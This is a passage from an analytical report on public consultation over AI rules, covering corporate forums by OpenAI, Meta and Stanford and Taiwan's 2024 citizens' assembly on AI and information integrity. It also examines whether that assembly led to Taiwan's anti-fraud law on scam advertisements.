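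People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, chance alone would give 50%. OpenAI also warns that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

This was a survey, not a mini-public, because participants had no briefing and never discussed the questions with one another. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each case in isolation. Someone might approve of a chatbot writing erotica, for instance, without considering children's safety or users who become emotionally dependent on it. OpenAI also did not later ask participants whether the proposed changes were what they had meant.

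OpenAI was unusually open about its decisions. It published the survey data and listed which proposals it had adopted and which it had not. It clarified its rule on political content for broad audiences, but declined for now to adopt proposals on erotica and on political content tailored to particular people. In its view, the survey could not capture some risks, such as people using its models for large-scale manipulation.

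The public also had the least influence over the strictest rules. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, from defaults that a user can change to limits that nobody outside OpenAI can override, and OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority. This is reasonable, because an online survey is a poor way to decide how a model should handle a request for help with a weapon. But as a result, OpenAI learned mostly about the public's views on tone and taste, and much less about their views on guardrails against serious harm.

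In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment and that public feedback of various kinds had led to many changes. Staff from across the company continued to approve the final text.

### Companies consult the public together

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash to take part in a single industry-wide forum in November 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part. The lab asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Collective Intelligence Project and other outside groups checked the briefing for balance, according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*.

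Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk, repetitive work but were cautious about medical and financial tasks. They became more open to those tasks if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural preferences rather than guess them from location or language.

A company that consults the public alone may fear that a costly rule will help its competitors. In a shared forum, several companies hear the same advice and could adopt it together, but they have not announced that they will do so. Cohere's chief AI officer said that the results underlined the importance of the company's existing priorities, and Meta's account, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, lists the findings without naming a product change. Stanford planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

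Meta held a separate forum that November on wearable devices such as AI glasses, with 550 people in the same two countries. It asked who should set the rules, a question companies seldom put to the public. Americans preferred to let individuals decide how to use the devices in public places, while Indians slightly preferred to leave the decision to governments. *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, which Meta updated in June 2026, describes no follow-up except that Meta's product teams "receive briefings" on the work.

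### Who kept control

The exercises differ a good deal in size and method, but in all of them the organiser or sponsor kept the final decision.

| Exercise | Who chose the questions | Who took part | Who could refuse the result | Published response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideathon workshops, 2023 | The ministry and the university it hired | 95 volunteers and invited experts | The government | Recommendations, with no promise to adopt them |
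| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | OpenAI and the ten teams | At least 500 people per team, under the grant terms | OpenAI | Lessons about methods |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 1,002 American adults | Anthropic | The full public constitution, and later one adopted principle |
| Meta's chatbot forum, 2023 | Meta and Stanford | 1,545 people in four countries | Meta | Three areas of influence, but no list of rejected proposals |
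| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | Proposals adopted and not adopted |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | Stanford and the companies | 503 people in the US and India | Each company | Findings only |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects let participants write statements or explain their preferences in their own words, so they had some say over the content. In Meta's forums, participants could only rate proposals that Meta and Stanford had written.

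### Borrowed legitimacy

Critics suspect a company can use these exercises to look democratic without giving up any power. Researchers call this "participation washing", and OpenAI listed it among the dangers when it launched its grants. A VentureBeat reporter asked whether OpenAI's programme was more than a "PR stunt" by a company under growing scrutiny from regulators.

The companies' choice of questions is the best evidence for the critics. Canning Malkin, a researcher on citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that whoever sets the agenda limits the discussion before anyone selects the participants. The companies mostly asked about personality, memory, privacy and tone. They did not ask whether to release a more capable model, or what safety tests it should pass first, although Ovadya and his colleagues cite that decision as an example of one worth putting to a panel. OpenAI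 limited its grants to model behaviour because it could test changes there, but acknowledged that the public could also help decide wider issues such as how to share AI's economic benefits.

The companies also promised little in advance. Democracy Technologies reports that Meta had made no agreement on how to follow up its 2023 forum, and that some participants were confused about why Meta was consulting them. Governments often promise only to consider a panel's advice, but voters and opposition parties can punish a government that ignores it, while a company's users can only complain or leave.

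Kris Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta, called the concern about follow-up "a fair question" and said the company's commitment was "very real", though it was still working out how best to use the results. Meta also says it designed the 2023 forum to settle basic values that could guide many later decisions. If so, the forum's influence is very difficult to check, because almost any later decision about privacy or transparency will be consistent with values that broad.

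In a more modest reply, OpenAI presented its grants as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement for it. Tyna Eloundou, a researcher on its Collective Alignment team, accepted that many people would call the goal a "moonshot". OpenAI also published the proposals it turned down, which is a better defence than either statement because a company interested only in publicity would have little reason to draw attention to them.

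Both sides may be overestimating how much legitimacy these forums can give a company. None of these exercises tested whether people who hadn't taken part became more willing to accept the company's rules. If people react to companies as the losing side reacted to parliament in the Irish experiment, a forum that changes nothing would do little for a company's legitimacy with the general public. It might still help the company with legislators and regulators, who are more likely to know about the forum and less likely to check what came of it.

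Democracy Technologies suggests that a company could answer the charge by committing to a specific response before the forum meets. For example, it could promise to adopt any proposal supported by 80% of participants in every country, or to publish, within three months, its reasons for refusing. Under that 80% rule, the 2023 results would not have given users the right to see and delete the conversations a chatbot remembers, because only 78% of Americans supported it.

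## Taiwan's 2024 citizens' assembly on AI and information integrity

In Taiwan, 447 people met online on the afternoon of 23 March 2024 to discuss how large internet platforms should use AI against false and misleading content. The Ministry of Digital Affairs called the event a citizens' deliberative assembly, but it was run as a Deliberative Poll, so participants did not draft or vote on a joint text. The ministry and its academic partners wrote up the recommendations afterwards.

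The topic was "information integrity", which Audrey Tang, then digital minister, described as an environment where people can rely on information and still encounter a variety of ideas. Tang later told a group of British consultants (archive.tw transcript, 2024) that the 2023 Ideathon workshops had already identified scams using deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) as one of the main harms. The 2024 event was meant to find out quickly which remedies people agreed on.

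### How the ministry found its participants

National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran the event for the Ministry of Digital Affairs, with help from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. According to the ministry's official report, *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers. The messages came from 111, a number reserved for the government, which helped people trust them. According to Tang, about 170,000 arrived. The organisers got 1,760 valid responses, about 1% of the messages delivered, which is below the usual 2 to 5%. They then chose participants to match the population by gender, age and region.

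Tang told the consultants that this was as rigorous as the best opinion polls and that legislators could be confident the group reflected the whole population. The group roughly matched the population on the traits the organisers controlled, although nobody from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part. But 88% of participants had a college or graduate education, and 93% needed a computer or the internet at work, whereas the organisers had aimed for about 54%, the share among Taiwanese employees in a 2021 government study.

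The results were weighted by gender, age and region, which could not correct for education or computer use. Weighting by computer use would hardly have helped, because only 32 of the 436 people in the analysis did not need a computer or the internet at work. Each of them would have had to count about six times to reach the target, making the results depend heavily on those 32 people's views.

Tang defended the online format by arguing that online deception affects people who are online, that nearly everyone in the relevant age groups has internet access, and that some older participants were glad not to travel. This is a good answer to the charge that the format excluded people, but the assembly still had too few participants who use a phone every day and never work at a computer. They see the same scam advertisements as office workers, and may have different views on whether labels and reporting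 tools would help.

The sample also wasn't entirely random. The organisers planned to recruit about 50 digital professionals separately, by sending the questionnaire to digital and news companies or sharing it on social networks, and to have them discuss the same topics in five groups of their own. On the day, 12 of the 44 groups consisted of digital workers, who made up 24% of the people analysed. The ministry published no separate results for the general public, so its percentages may include people who never received a random text message.

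The ministry gives 447 participants in one place and 436 in another. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) explains that 436 people stayed throughout and completed both questionnaires. But the ministry lists the 436 as 233 men and 213 women, which adds up to 446. The number of men is probably a misprint for 223, which gives the right total and comes close to the published percentages. These discrepancies are too small to affect the results much.

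### An afternoon on Stanford's platform

Seven academics and other experts met in February to advise on the briefing and suggest speakers. The briefing explained generative AI and gave arguments for and against each proposal. Two videos of about four and a half minutes introduced the discussions, which covered four questions over two sessions:

- Should large platforms regulate themselves more strictly, or should the government supervise them more closely?
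- How should platforms use AI to help people analyse new threats to information integrity?
- How should platforms use AI to help users maintain information integrity?
- How should platforms use AI to raise the standards for it?

Only the first question offered participants a real choice. The other three were based on the assumption that platforms should use AI for these purposes, so participants who preferred that platforms not use it had to say so separately.

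The participants met in groups of about ten, moderated by software instead of a human facilitator. A ministry official said that an "AI robot" led each table, which overstates what the software does. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe the platform, which they helped to build, in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. Meta's forums used the same platform. Participants click a button to join a queue for 45-second turns. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software prompts everyone. It also privately prompts anyone who has been quiet for about three minutes, and may include an argument from the briefing that the group has neglected.

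AI transcribes the discussion, tracks which arguments have come up, and flags possible abuse to human supervisors. It does not correct false statements or sum up what people think. A group can vote to move on to the next topic, and the software moves the group on without a vote if the discussion runs far over time.

The lack of human facilitators may not have mattered much. Gelauff and his co-authors cite a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a facilitator, by video with a facilitator, or on this platform without one. Opinions changed by similar amounts in all three formats.

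The shortage of time is a bigger concern. The schedule allowed two hours of group discussion, but according to Stanford's records, the 468 people assigned to a group spent an average of about 75 minutes in it. That average includes people who arrived late or left early. Even so, if ten people share 75 minutes equally, each can speak for at most seven or eight minutes.

Each group then chose two questions for a panel of experts. The ministry's report mentions eight experts, while its announcement after the event mentions ten. The organisers condensed the groups' questions into ten main concerns, many about enforcement. Participants asked how Taiwan could make foreign companies pay fines, and whether the fines would be larger than the profits from breaking the rules. They also asked how officials could judge whether content was true without suppressing free speech. In a speech on archive.tw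 (2025), Tang said that "bridging ideas" that appealed to several groups went forward to the full session, but the ministry's report mentions only questions.

### Support that was high and mostly fell

Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the organisers counted a score of 6 or more as support. The ministry published the final percentages and how much they had changed, so the starting percentages can be calculated.

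| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Heavy fines for platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Suspend offending AI systems until they have been reviewed and corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
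| Suspend users who seriously break the standards | 91.8% | 86.9% | −4.9 |
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms should detect and label AI-generated content automatically | 92.8% | 88.4% | −4.4 |
| An easy way for users to report content or appeal | 90.3% | 81.9% | −8.4 |
| An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% | −4.3 |
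| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Support fell for 14 of the 17 proposals in the ministry's report. Support for requiring platforms to adopt new technology that detects AI-generated content rose 2.6 points, to 89%. The average score for adding information integrity to the government's tests of AI models also rose very slightly.

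The ministry concluded that participants had become more cautious, which is plausible because their questions to the experts were largely about practical difficulties. Participants also became more aware of the benefits and harms of AI. The share who thought AI had a positive effect on daily life rose from 67% to 77%, and the share who saw a negative effect rose from 16% to 35%.

The most important result is the fall in support for disclosing algorithms, which the ministry does not explain. Participants may have decided that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help scammers avoid detection. Some people who stopped supporting it may have become unsure rather than opposed, since a score of 5 counted as neutral. A minister relying on an ordinary poll would have thought that five in six people wanted this rule, but little more than half still did after an afternoon's discussion.

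The government would have got much the same answer from a poll on almost everything else, including heavy fines, which about 90% of participants supported before the event and 86% supported afterwards. Tang largely accepted this, telling the consultants that people already felt the harm from deepfake fraud and that a more detailed discussion would therefore not have made the process more legitimate.

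Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, depending on how many people changed sides in each direction. The ministry didn't publish those numbers. For example, a net fall of 4.4 points on fines would be within the normal range of chance if a quarter of participants had changed sides, but would probably be a real change if only a tenth had.

The ministry's report also mentions no control group. Without one, the ministry can't rule out that news coverage, or answering the same questions twice, caused some of the smaller falls. Either seems much less likely to have caused a 27.5-point fall on a technical proposal about algorithms.

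### Who should take responsibility

The results don't show whether participants preferred that platforms regulate themselves or that the government supervise them more closely. After the discussions, 85.3% of participants agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility, and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least 71.5% agreed with both. Participants rated the two statements separately, and many probably took "primary" to mean "a great deal of".

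This makes it easy to quote the results selectively. In summarising the event, the ministry said that 85% of citizens believed platforms should strengthen self-regulation and take primary responsibility, but didn't mention the slightly larger share who gave that responsibility to the government. Participedia's summary does the same. A campaigner for stricter laws could quote the other figure just as accurately. The organisers could have avoided this by making participants choose, for instance by asking them who should act first when a platform fails to remove a fake video.

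### Trust and knowledge

Trust in the ministry rose from 59.0% to 68.2%. Tang said the organisers had measured it because legislators wanted to know whether people trusted the ministry to hold companies such as Facebook and TikTok to account. The increase isn't strong evidence of a lasting change, because the ministry was sponsoring the event and participants answered soon after an afternoon they had generally enjoyed. Trust in academics and experts rose by about as much, from 61% to 71%. Trust in people in the participants' own communities, who had nothing to do with the assembly, also rose, from 40% to 48%, so part of the ministry's increase was probably general goodwill.

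Tang also told the consultants that more than 85% of participants were happy for the state to hold slightly more power. That is close to the levels of support for fines and for government responsibility, but well above the 68% who trusted the ministry itself. All these percentages describe only participants, so they are not evidence of wider public support.

Participants' average quiz score rose from 3.48 to 3.97 correct answers. They gave the briefing and the expert session an average of 8.0 out of 10, and the group discussions 7.0. The lower rating is a slight concern for a method based on discussion, and it may reflect how little time each person had to speak.

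### From answers to recommendations

The ministry announced three outcomes in *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*. The first was that the public should help shape AI rules and the penalties for breaking them. The second was that large platforms should identify doubtful content or give people a reliable way to verify it. The third was that platforms should manage information and security well enough that people can easily choose a trustworthy platform.

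These are reasonable summaries of what many participants said and supported, but the participants never approved the wording. None of the three mentions algorithm disclosure, the subject on which participants' views changed most. The ministry also linked the results to the government's draft anti-fraud law, which included new duties for online advertising platforms.

### The meeting with the technology companies

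On 17 April, less than four weeks later, Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only officials and company staff spoke at the meeting, according to the transcript in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. Tang asked the companies to respond to three requests that had won very high support:

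- make clear when people are dealing with generative AI, and show its sources
- temporarily suspend accounts that persistently post deceptive content
- put a label, watermark or digital signature on AI-generated images, audio and video.

Tang also invited the companies to let Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, which the ministry had set up in December 2023, test their language models.

| Company | Response on labels and deceptive content | Response on testing |
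|---|---|---|
| Meta | Supported labelling, but said AI-generated content was not necessarily harmful | Anyone could test its open models, and it would pass the centre's standards to its product teams |
| Google | Described its watermarks and a new disclosure tool on YouTube | Preferred to provide documentation, but would ask its team about early access |
| Microsoft | Sent a statement after the meeting that cited its existing commitments | Declined to comment, because it licensed its model from OpenAI |
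| OpenAI | Described the origin data it adds to images, and admitted that a screenshot removes it | Suggested access similar to its existing programme for researchers |

The companies mostly described things they were already doing or had announced, so their answers are poor evidence that the assembly changed company policy. Google, for instance, had launched its YouTube tool in March and could not yet say when it would start penalising people who failed to disclose AI-generated content. The meeting did get the companies to explain their policies on the public record, and Tang followed up on vague answers. Tang said the ministry was not speaking as a regulator, but it had become the authority for large online advertising platforms that same week, so the companies had good reason to cooperate.

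The discussion about testing was more contentious. Google's representative argued that submitting a model for evaluation could conflict with privacy, security and trade secrets. Tang explained that the centre did not need the model itself and wanted only to send it questions shortly before its release in Taiwan. Google had understood the request differently and promised to consult its team. The Ministry of Digital Affairs said in its press release that the participating companies had a positive attitude towards evaluation, and that Meta and OpenAI had agreed in principle. OpenAI had agreed, but Meta had mostly pointed out that its models were open to anyone. "Positive" also hardly describes Google, which had reservations, or Microsoft, which refused to comment.

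Tang later compared the meeting favourably with vTaiwan, saying that getting answers from all the parties used to take days or months and now took an afternoon. The meeting was faster, but the citizens had no opportunity to challenge the companies' answers because they had finished their work before the companies arrived. In vTaiwan's Uber consultation, participants had questioned the company directly and discovered that its representatives couldn't name their insurer.

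### Citizens as evaluators of AI

One of the assembly's more unusual recommendations was that ordinary people, not only experts, should help evaluate AI. According to the ministry, participants wanted clear, public criteria for assessing platforms and AI products, and more chances for users and citizens to take part in the assessments.

The evaluation centre could test some qualities of a model automatically, such as whether it uses the Taiwanese word for "potato". But ideas such as fairness, integrity and even accuracy depend partly on what people take them to mean, and researchers may not define them as the public would. Tang thought regular assemblies could act as a kind of jury on these definitions and alert the government to new harms, such as emotional manipulation or addiction. This role would suit a panel because its members would be judging values rather than technical details.

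Tang told the companies that the ministry aimed to hold such assemblies at least twice a year. Tang put the price of using the platform at a couple of thousand US dollars, far less than bringing everyone together by high-speed rail. But Tang left the ministry in May 2024. Gelauff and colleagues list every event on Stanford's platform with at least 100 participants up to December 2025, and none after March 2024 took place in Taiwan. The ministry may have held smaller events or used another method.

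The evaluation centre has continued its work. Taiwan News reported in August 2026 that the centre had assessed 163 language models on their grasp of traditional Chinese, understanding of Taiwanese society and alignment with Taiwan's values. The article doesn't mention any role for citizens in the evaluations or identify who decided what Taiwan's values are.

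## Whether the 2024 assembly produced Taiwan's law on scam advertisements

Audrey Tang has repeatedly told audiences that the March 2024 assembly led to a law. In one talk, Tang said that three of the citizens' ideas survived the final vote, that more than 85% of participants were happy with the package, and that the other 15% could live with it. "So, it became law," Tang said, adding that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025 and that the problem was "all but solved". If all of this were true, Taiwan would have the clearest case so far of a citizen panel changing an AI rule that then worked.

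The digital ministry's records don't support much of this account. Its report on the assembly lists no vote on the measures Tang describes, and the government had enacted or planned the most important ones before the citizens met. Scam advertisements seem to have become much rarer in Taiwan, but factors other than the law contributed a lot to the decline.

### The measures Tang describes

Tang names different measures on different occasions. In one account, Tang mentions making social media companies liable for the full damage when a scam succeeds, and slowing connections to their videos. In another, Tang says "we translated those ideas into law" and cites an amended law on digital signatures as well as the anti-fraud act. The third idea was therefore probably that advertisers should prove who they are with a digital signature.

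None of these three measures is among the proposals in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' published results. The proposal closest to liability was heavy fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity, but fines go to the state, not to victims. The closest the results come to advertiser verification is a remark that participants leaned towards giving every user a unique anonymous digital ID, which is almost the opposite of making advertisers reveal their names.

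Tang also says that the ideas came from the public before the assembly met, when people were asked in 200,000 text messages what Taiwan should do and "chimed in with their ideas". The ministry, however, describes the messages as invitations. Its recruitment questionnaire may have included an open question, but the ministry published no answers to one. Participants may also have raised liability or verification in their small groups, though neither is among the ten main concerns that the organisers drew from the groups' questions.

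The 85% figure has a similar problem, because participants rated each proposal separately and never voted on a package. Four of the proposals ended with between 85% and 87% support, so Tang may have meant one of those, or a rough average. The ministry didn't publish how many people opposed each proposal, so there is no basis for saying that the remaining 15% could live with the result, and some of them may have rated it zero.

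One part of the law matches the poll. Nearly 90% of participants wanted platforms to make users label AI-generated content, and the law requires advertisements to carry a disclosure when they show a person's likeness made with AI or deepfake technology.

### What the government had already planned

The dates make it possible to separate what the government was doing anyway from what it might have added after hearing from the citizens.

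| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | An amended securities law on online investment advertisements is promulgated |
| 7 March 2024 | Tang tells legislators that the digital ministry will regulate large advertising platforms |
| 21 March 2024 | The Interior Ministry says it is drafting an anti-fraud law |
| 23 March 2024 | The assembly meets |
| 9 May 2024 | The cabinet approves the anti-fraud bill |
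| May 2024 | Parliament passes the amended law on digital signatures |
| 12 July 2024 | Parliament passes the anti-fraud act, which takes effect on 31 July |
| 30 November 2024 | Four large platforms become subject to a 24-hour deadline for dealing with scam advertisements |
| May 2025 | The digital ministry fines Meta over two advertisements |

The idea of checking advertisers predates the assembly by at least a year. In March 2023 the Taipei Times quoted an official who said that sponsors of investment advertisements must apply in person, and that Meta, Google and Line, a messaging company, were responsible for the advertisements they ran. The securities law that followed in June ordered social media platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products, according to a December 2025 Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management. Platforms also had to remove suspected investment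 scams within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 each time, as Chung and Chung report in *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*.

Tang explains in *AI against AI*, a post on a government website, that the same amendment made a platform jointly liable for a victim's losses if it ignored a report about the advertisement for more than 24 hours. So by Tang's own account, Taiwan had adopted the most striking of the citizens' supposed ideas the year before they met.

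The day before the assembly, Taipei Times reported that the Interior Ministry was also drafting a wider anti-fraud bill, which would cover fraud committed with generative AI, and meant to submit it to parliament by the end of April. Two weeks earlier, Tang had told legislators that the economics ministry had agreed to hand over its authority over large advertising platforms. Tang also asked them to pass the digital signature amendments quickly to make impersonating people harder, according to Taipei Times.

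Soon after the assembly, Tang explained the plan in more detail in a discussion that the ministry published as *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*. The government was going to require all advertisers to use a digital signature. The signature amendment was already in parliament, where Tang thought all three parties had endorsed it and were competing over how soon it should apply to government bodies. Officials had also defined advertising platforms in the anti-fraud bill in a way that excluded Wikipedia and PTT, a Taiwanese discussion forum. Tang used the assembly to support this plan, which the government already had, citing it as evidence that citizens were "in favor of" digital signatures and more oversight of platforms.

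### From the cabinet's bill to the law

The cabinet's bill of 9 May required foreign platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan and remove scam advertisements when ordered to. Chin's *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams* reports fines of NT$2.5 million to NT$25 million for platforms that refused, and bandwidth limits or a complete block for severe breaches. Platforms would also have to verify and disclose their advertisers' identities, according to *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures* (2024), a news item from the European Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan (ECCT).

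The bill included both verification and slower connections, but the ministry does not report polling on either. Tang's list of the citizens' proposals is closer to the bill than to the assembly's published results. Tang was working on the bill and the assembly during the same few weeks and may have confused the two afterwards.

Parliament passed the law in July, nearly four months after the assembly, although Tang has also said that it came only two months after. The cabinet had approved its bill within seven weeks of the assembly. In May, parliament passed a different measure, the digital signature amendment, which it had received before the assembly met.

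The ministry was more careful than its former minister. Its first summary, in March, said only that the citizens' views would provide "important references" for AI policy. In April, after the meeting with the technology companies, it promised to "continue to urge" platforms to identify and analyse information, and didn't mention the anti-fraud bill. The final report says that the feedback from citizens and companies "aligns with" the draft. The heading of that section, "Advocating for Legislation based on Public Feedback", suggests a stronger link, but the text claims only agreement. It cites the ban on fraudulent content in advertisements and the disclosure rule for AI-generated likenesses, and doesn't credit the citizens with advertiser verification or platform liability.

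### Cause, cover or coincidence

The best argument for Tang's version is that the bill wasn't finished when the assembly met. According to Taipei Times, the cabinet convened several ministries, including Tang's, to work on it in early April, so officials had the assembly's results during the last weeks of drafting. The 2023 law covered only financial advertisements, while the 2024 rules covered all advertisements. The government could have decided on that extension after 23 March, though the public record doesn't show exactly when it did. But the ministry doesn't report asking participants about the extension, so even a late decision would be weak evidence that they caused it.

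The disclosure rule is more likely to have come from the assembly. Participants discussed labels and strongly supported them, and the ministry itself linked the rule to the assembly. But officials could easily have thought of it without help, because deepfakes were already a political issue. In the same week as the assembly, the Interior Ministry was presenting its bill as an answer to AI-enabled fraud, and an opposition legislator had recently shown the premier two fake videos in parliament and asked which was false.

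A weaker claim is that the assembly made the law easier to pass. Tang has sometimes described it this way, saying that the package went to parliament, where legislators deliberated and wrote the law. The assembly doesn't seem to have sped up the drafting, because the cabinet approved the bill on 9 May, slightly after the Interior Ministry had aimed to send it to parliament. Parliament then passed it in two months "without much debate", as Lo, a Taiwanese law professor, wrote at the time. Lo saw this as a sign of broad consensus and of how fed up people were with fraud.

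Legislators probably didn't need much political cover to vote for tougher rules, since doing so was unlikely to lose them their seats. At the committee meeting two weeks before the assembly, an opposition member attacked Tang's ministry for failing to curb scams, and said that about 60% of people received a scam call or saw a fraudulent advertisement at least once a week. The assembly may have been more useful with the technology companies, because it let Tang present demands on labelling as the wishes of the public. But the companies' answers in April mostly described what they were already doing.

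Coincidence is therefore the best explanation for the overlap between the law's main provisions and the assembly's proposals. Liability for investment scams was already law, the government had long wanted to verify advertisers, and the bill was in preparation before the assembly met. The assembly may have contributed to the disclosure rule and given ministers more confidence, but there is little evidence of either effect. Chin's report on the cabinet's press conference, which Tang attended, doesn't mention the assembly.

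The government could settle much of this question by publishing the bill as it stood on 22 March 2024. If that draft lacked the disclosure rule and the version of 9 May included it, the assembly could reasonably claim credit for the rule. If the rule was already in the March draft, the claim that citizens wrote the law would have little support.

### How far the advertisements fell

The 94% in Tang's account appears to come from the digital ministry. The ministry told Reuters in December 2025 that stricter rules over the past year had cut investment scam advertisements by 96% and impersonation scam advertisements by 94%. Tang merges the two categories into "deepfake investment scams" and describes a fall in advertisements as a fall in scams. Reuters doesn't explain how the ministry counted the advertisements.

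Reuters had also obtained internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. By Meta's own calculations, about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan before the new rules broke at least one of its policies on false advertising or banned products. That advertising was worth about $342 million a year. Unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. Meta tested the effect of verification in the markets that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore, and found that scam advertisements fell immediately by up to 29%.

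Meta's 29% cut and the ministry's 96% cut could both be right. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification alone, while the ministry measured the effect of everything that happened over about a year, and only for two kinds of scam. As a rough illustration, if both figures described the same advertisements, verification would leave 71 of every 100, and other measures would have to remove about 67 of those to reach 96%. Verification might also become more effective with time, because a banned advertiser can no longer return the next day under an invented name.

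Taiwan also had many other measures against scam advertisements. The Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that it had built an AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platforms and a portal where people could report them. *數發部網路詐騙通報破百萬* (2026), an article from Taiwan's national news agency, CNA, says that by July 2026 the portal had received more than a million reports and the authorities had taken down over 500,000 scam messages. The ministry had also noticed a decline in celebrity and investment scams after Meta introduced extra measures in September 2024, before the 24-hour deadline applied. This timing doesn't count against the law, because it had been in force since July 2024 and Meta may well have acted in anticipation of the deadline.

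The documents suggest that the threat of large fines mattered a great deal. Meta asked for more time to comply with the 2023 law, and Taiwanese regulators agreed but were unhappy with what it did next. In 2024 they told the company that it would have to verify every advertiser and would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. The company rushed to comply. Participants in the assembly had asked whether fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules, and these fines would have done so.

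### Where the blocked advertisements went

Verification in one country also moved some of the harm elsewhere. Scammers often choose several countries for the same advertisement, and when Meta blocked such an advertisement in Taiwan, its system showed the advertisement more often to people in the other countries. According to a March 2025 document, revenue was "redistributed/rerouted" to those countries and the harm would follow. Meta's analysts concluded that the company would mostly be relocating scams unless it enforced verification everywhere. Meta estimated that doing so would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue in lost business. Its spokesperson told Reuters that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best with other tools.

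This makes Taiwan's law look better when judged by its effects in Taiwan than by its effects elsewhere. In December 2026 the European Commission said it had found "millions of these deceptive advertisements" on Facebook and Instagram (Channel NewsAsia, *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*, 2026). Nobody has shown how many of them would otherwise have run in Taiwan. But a government that copies the Taiwanese rule should expect some of the scam advertisements it keeps out to run in neighbouring countries instead.

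### Fraud losses and enforcement in 2026

Taiwanese people have also been losing less money to fraud. 魯 (2026), in *數字會說話！*, reports cabinet figures comparing August 2024, when the government set up an anti-fraud command centre, with the situation two years later:

| Type of fraud | Change in monthly cases | Change in monthly losses |
|---|---|---|
| All telephone and online fraud | −43% | −71% |
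| Fake investments | −83% | −89% |
| Fake buyers who defraud sellers | −84% | −84% |
| Romance scams involving investments | −40% | −46% |
| Scammers posing as police or prosecutors | −18% | −35% |
| Shopping scams through online posts and one-page websites | +56% | +733% |

Losses fell most for fake investments, the main target of the advertising rules, and much less for impersonation of police and prosecutors, which usually starts with a phone call. We would expect this difference if the rules worked. But losses to fake-buyer scams, which don't depend on paid advertisements, fell almost as sharply as losses to fake investments, so something else must have helped too. The cabinet partly credits the fall in investment fraud to bank staff who question customers at the counter and to faster action on suspicious accounts.

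Some scammers may have changed their methods instead of giving up. Losses from shopping scams were more than eight times as high as in August 2024, though they still made up only about 9% of the total. These scams involve goods such as pomelos, passion fruit and electronics, so each victim tends to lose far less than in a fake investment.

The cabinet's comparison starts in the month after the act took effect, so it can't show whether losses changed at that point. Police recorded losses of NT$8.8 billion for the whole of 2023, according to Taipei Times, whereas SETN's *最新打詐成果曝光！* (2026), a report by a Taiwanese broadcaster, gives NT$8.9 billion for June 2025 alone. Monthly losses are unlikely to have risen twelvefold, so the two series almost certainly count different things, and the older one can't serve as a baseline. In the newer series, losses fell to NT$4.7 billion in June 2026, 47%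 lower than a year earlier.

Tang's claim that people in Taiwan no longer see deepfake advertisements is too strong. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reported in September 2026 that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements there between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. More than 3.1 million of these removals came in 2026 (蘇, 2026, *Meta最新數據公開！*), or about 480,000 a month, compared with about 350,000 a month before. Meta may be catching more of the advertisements before anyone sees them, but scammers are clearly still trying to run them.

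Some scam advertisements still get through. In August 2026 the digital ministry fined Meta NT$5 million for failing to disclose AI-generated or deepfake likenesses in advertising, and another NT$5 million for failing to deal with scam advertisements. The first fine enforced the disclosure rule, the only rule with a plausible link to the assembly. Meta replied that it had handled more than 99% of reported addresses within 24 hours, according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬*.

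Critics think the enforcement is too gentle. In 2025 the government fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations, far less than the $342 million a year that rule-breaking advertisements had been worth to the company. SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！* reports that in September 2026 opposition legislators put the average fine at NT$31,000 a case and said that nine in ten scam advertisements came from Meta's platforms. They want the government to set clear standards for fines and to use the legal maximum of NT$100 million. Taipei Times reported that in 2025 the ministry defended fining Meta over only two advertisements by saying the company had complied with the law in the other cases. If the threat of fines changed Meta's behaviour, a low total could be a sign of success, but the company has to keep believing that large fines are possible.

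### The AI Basic Act

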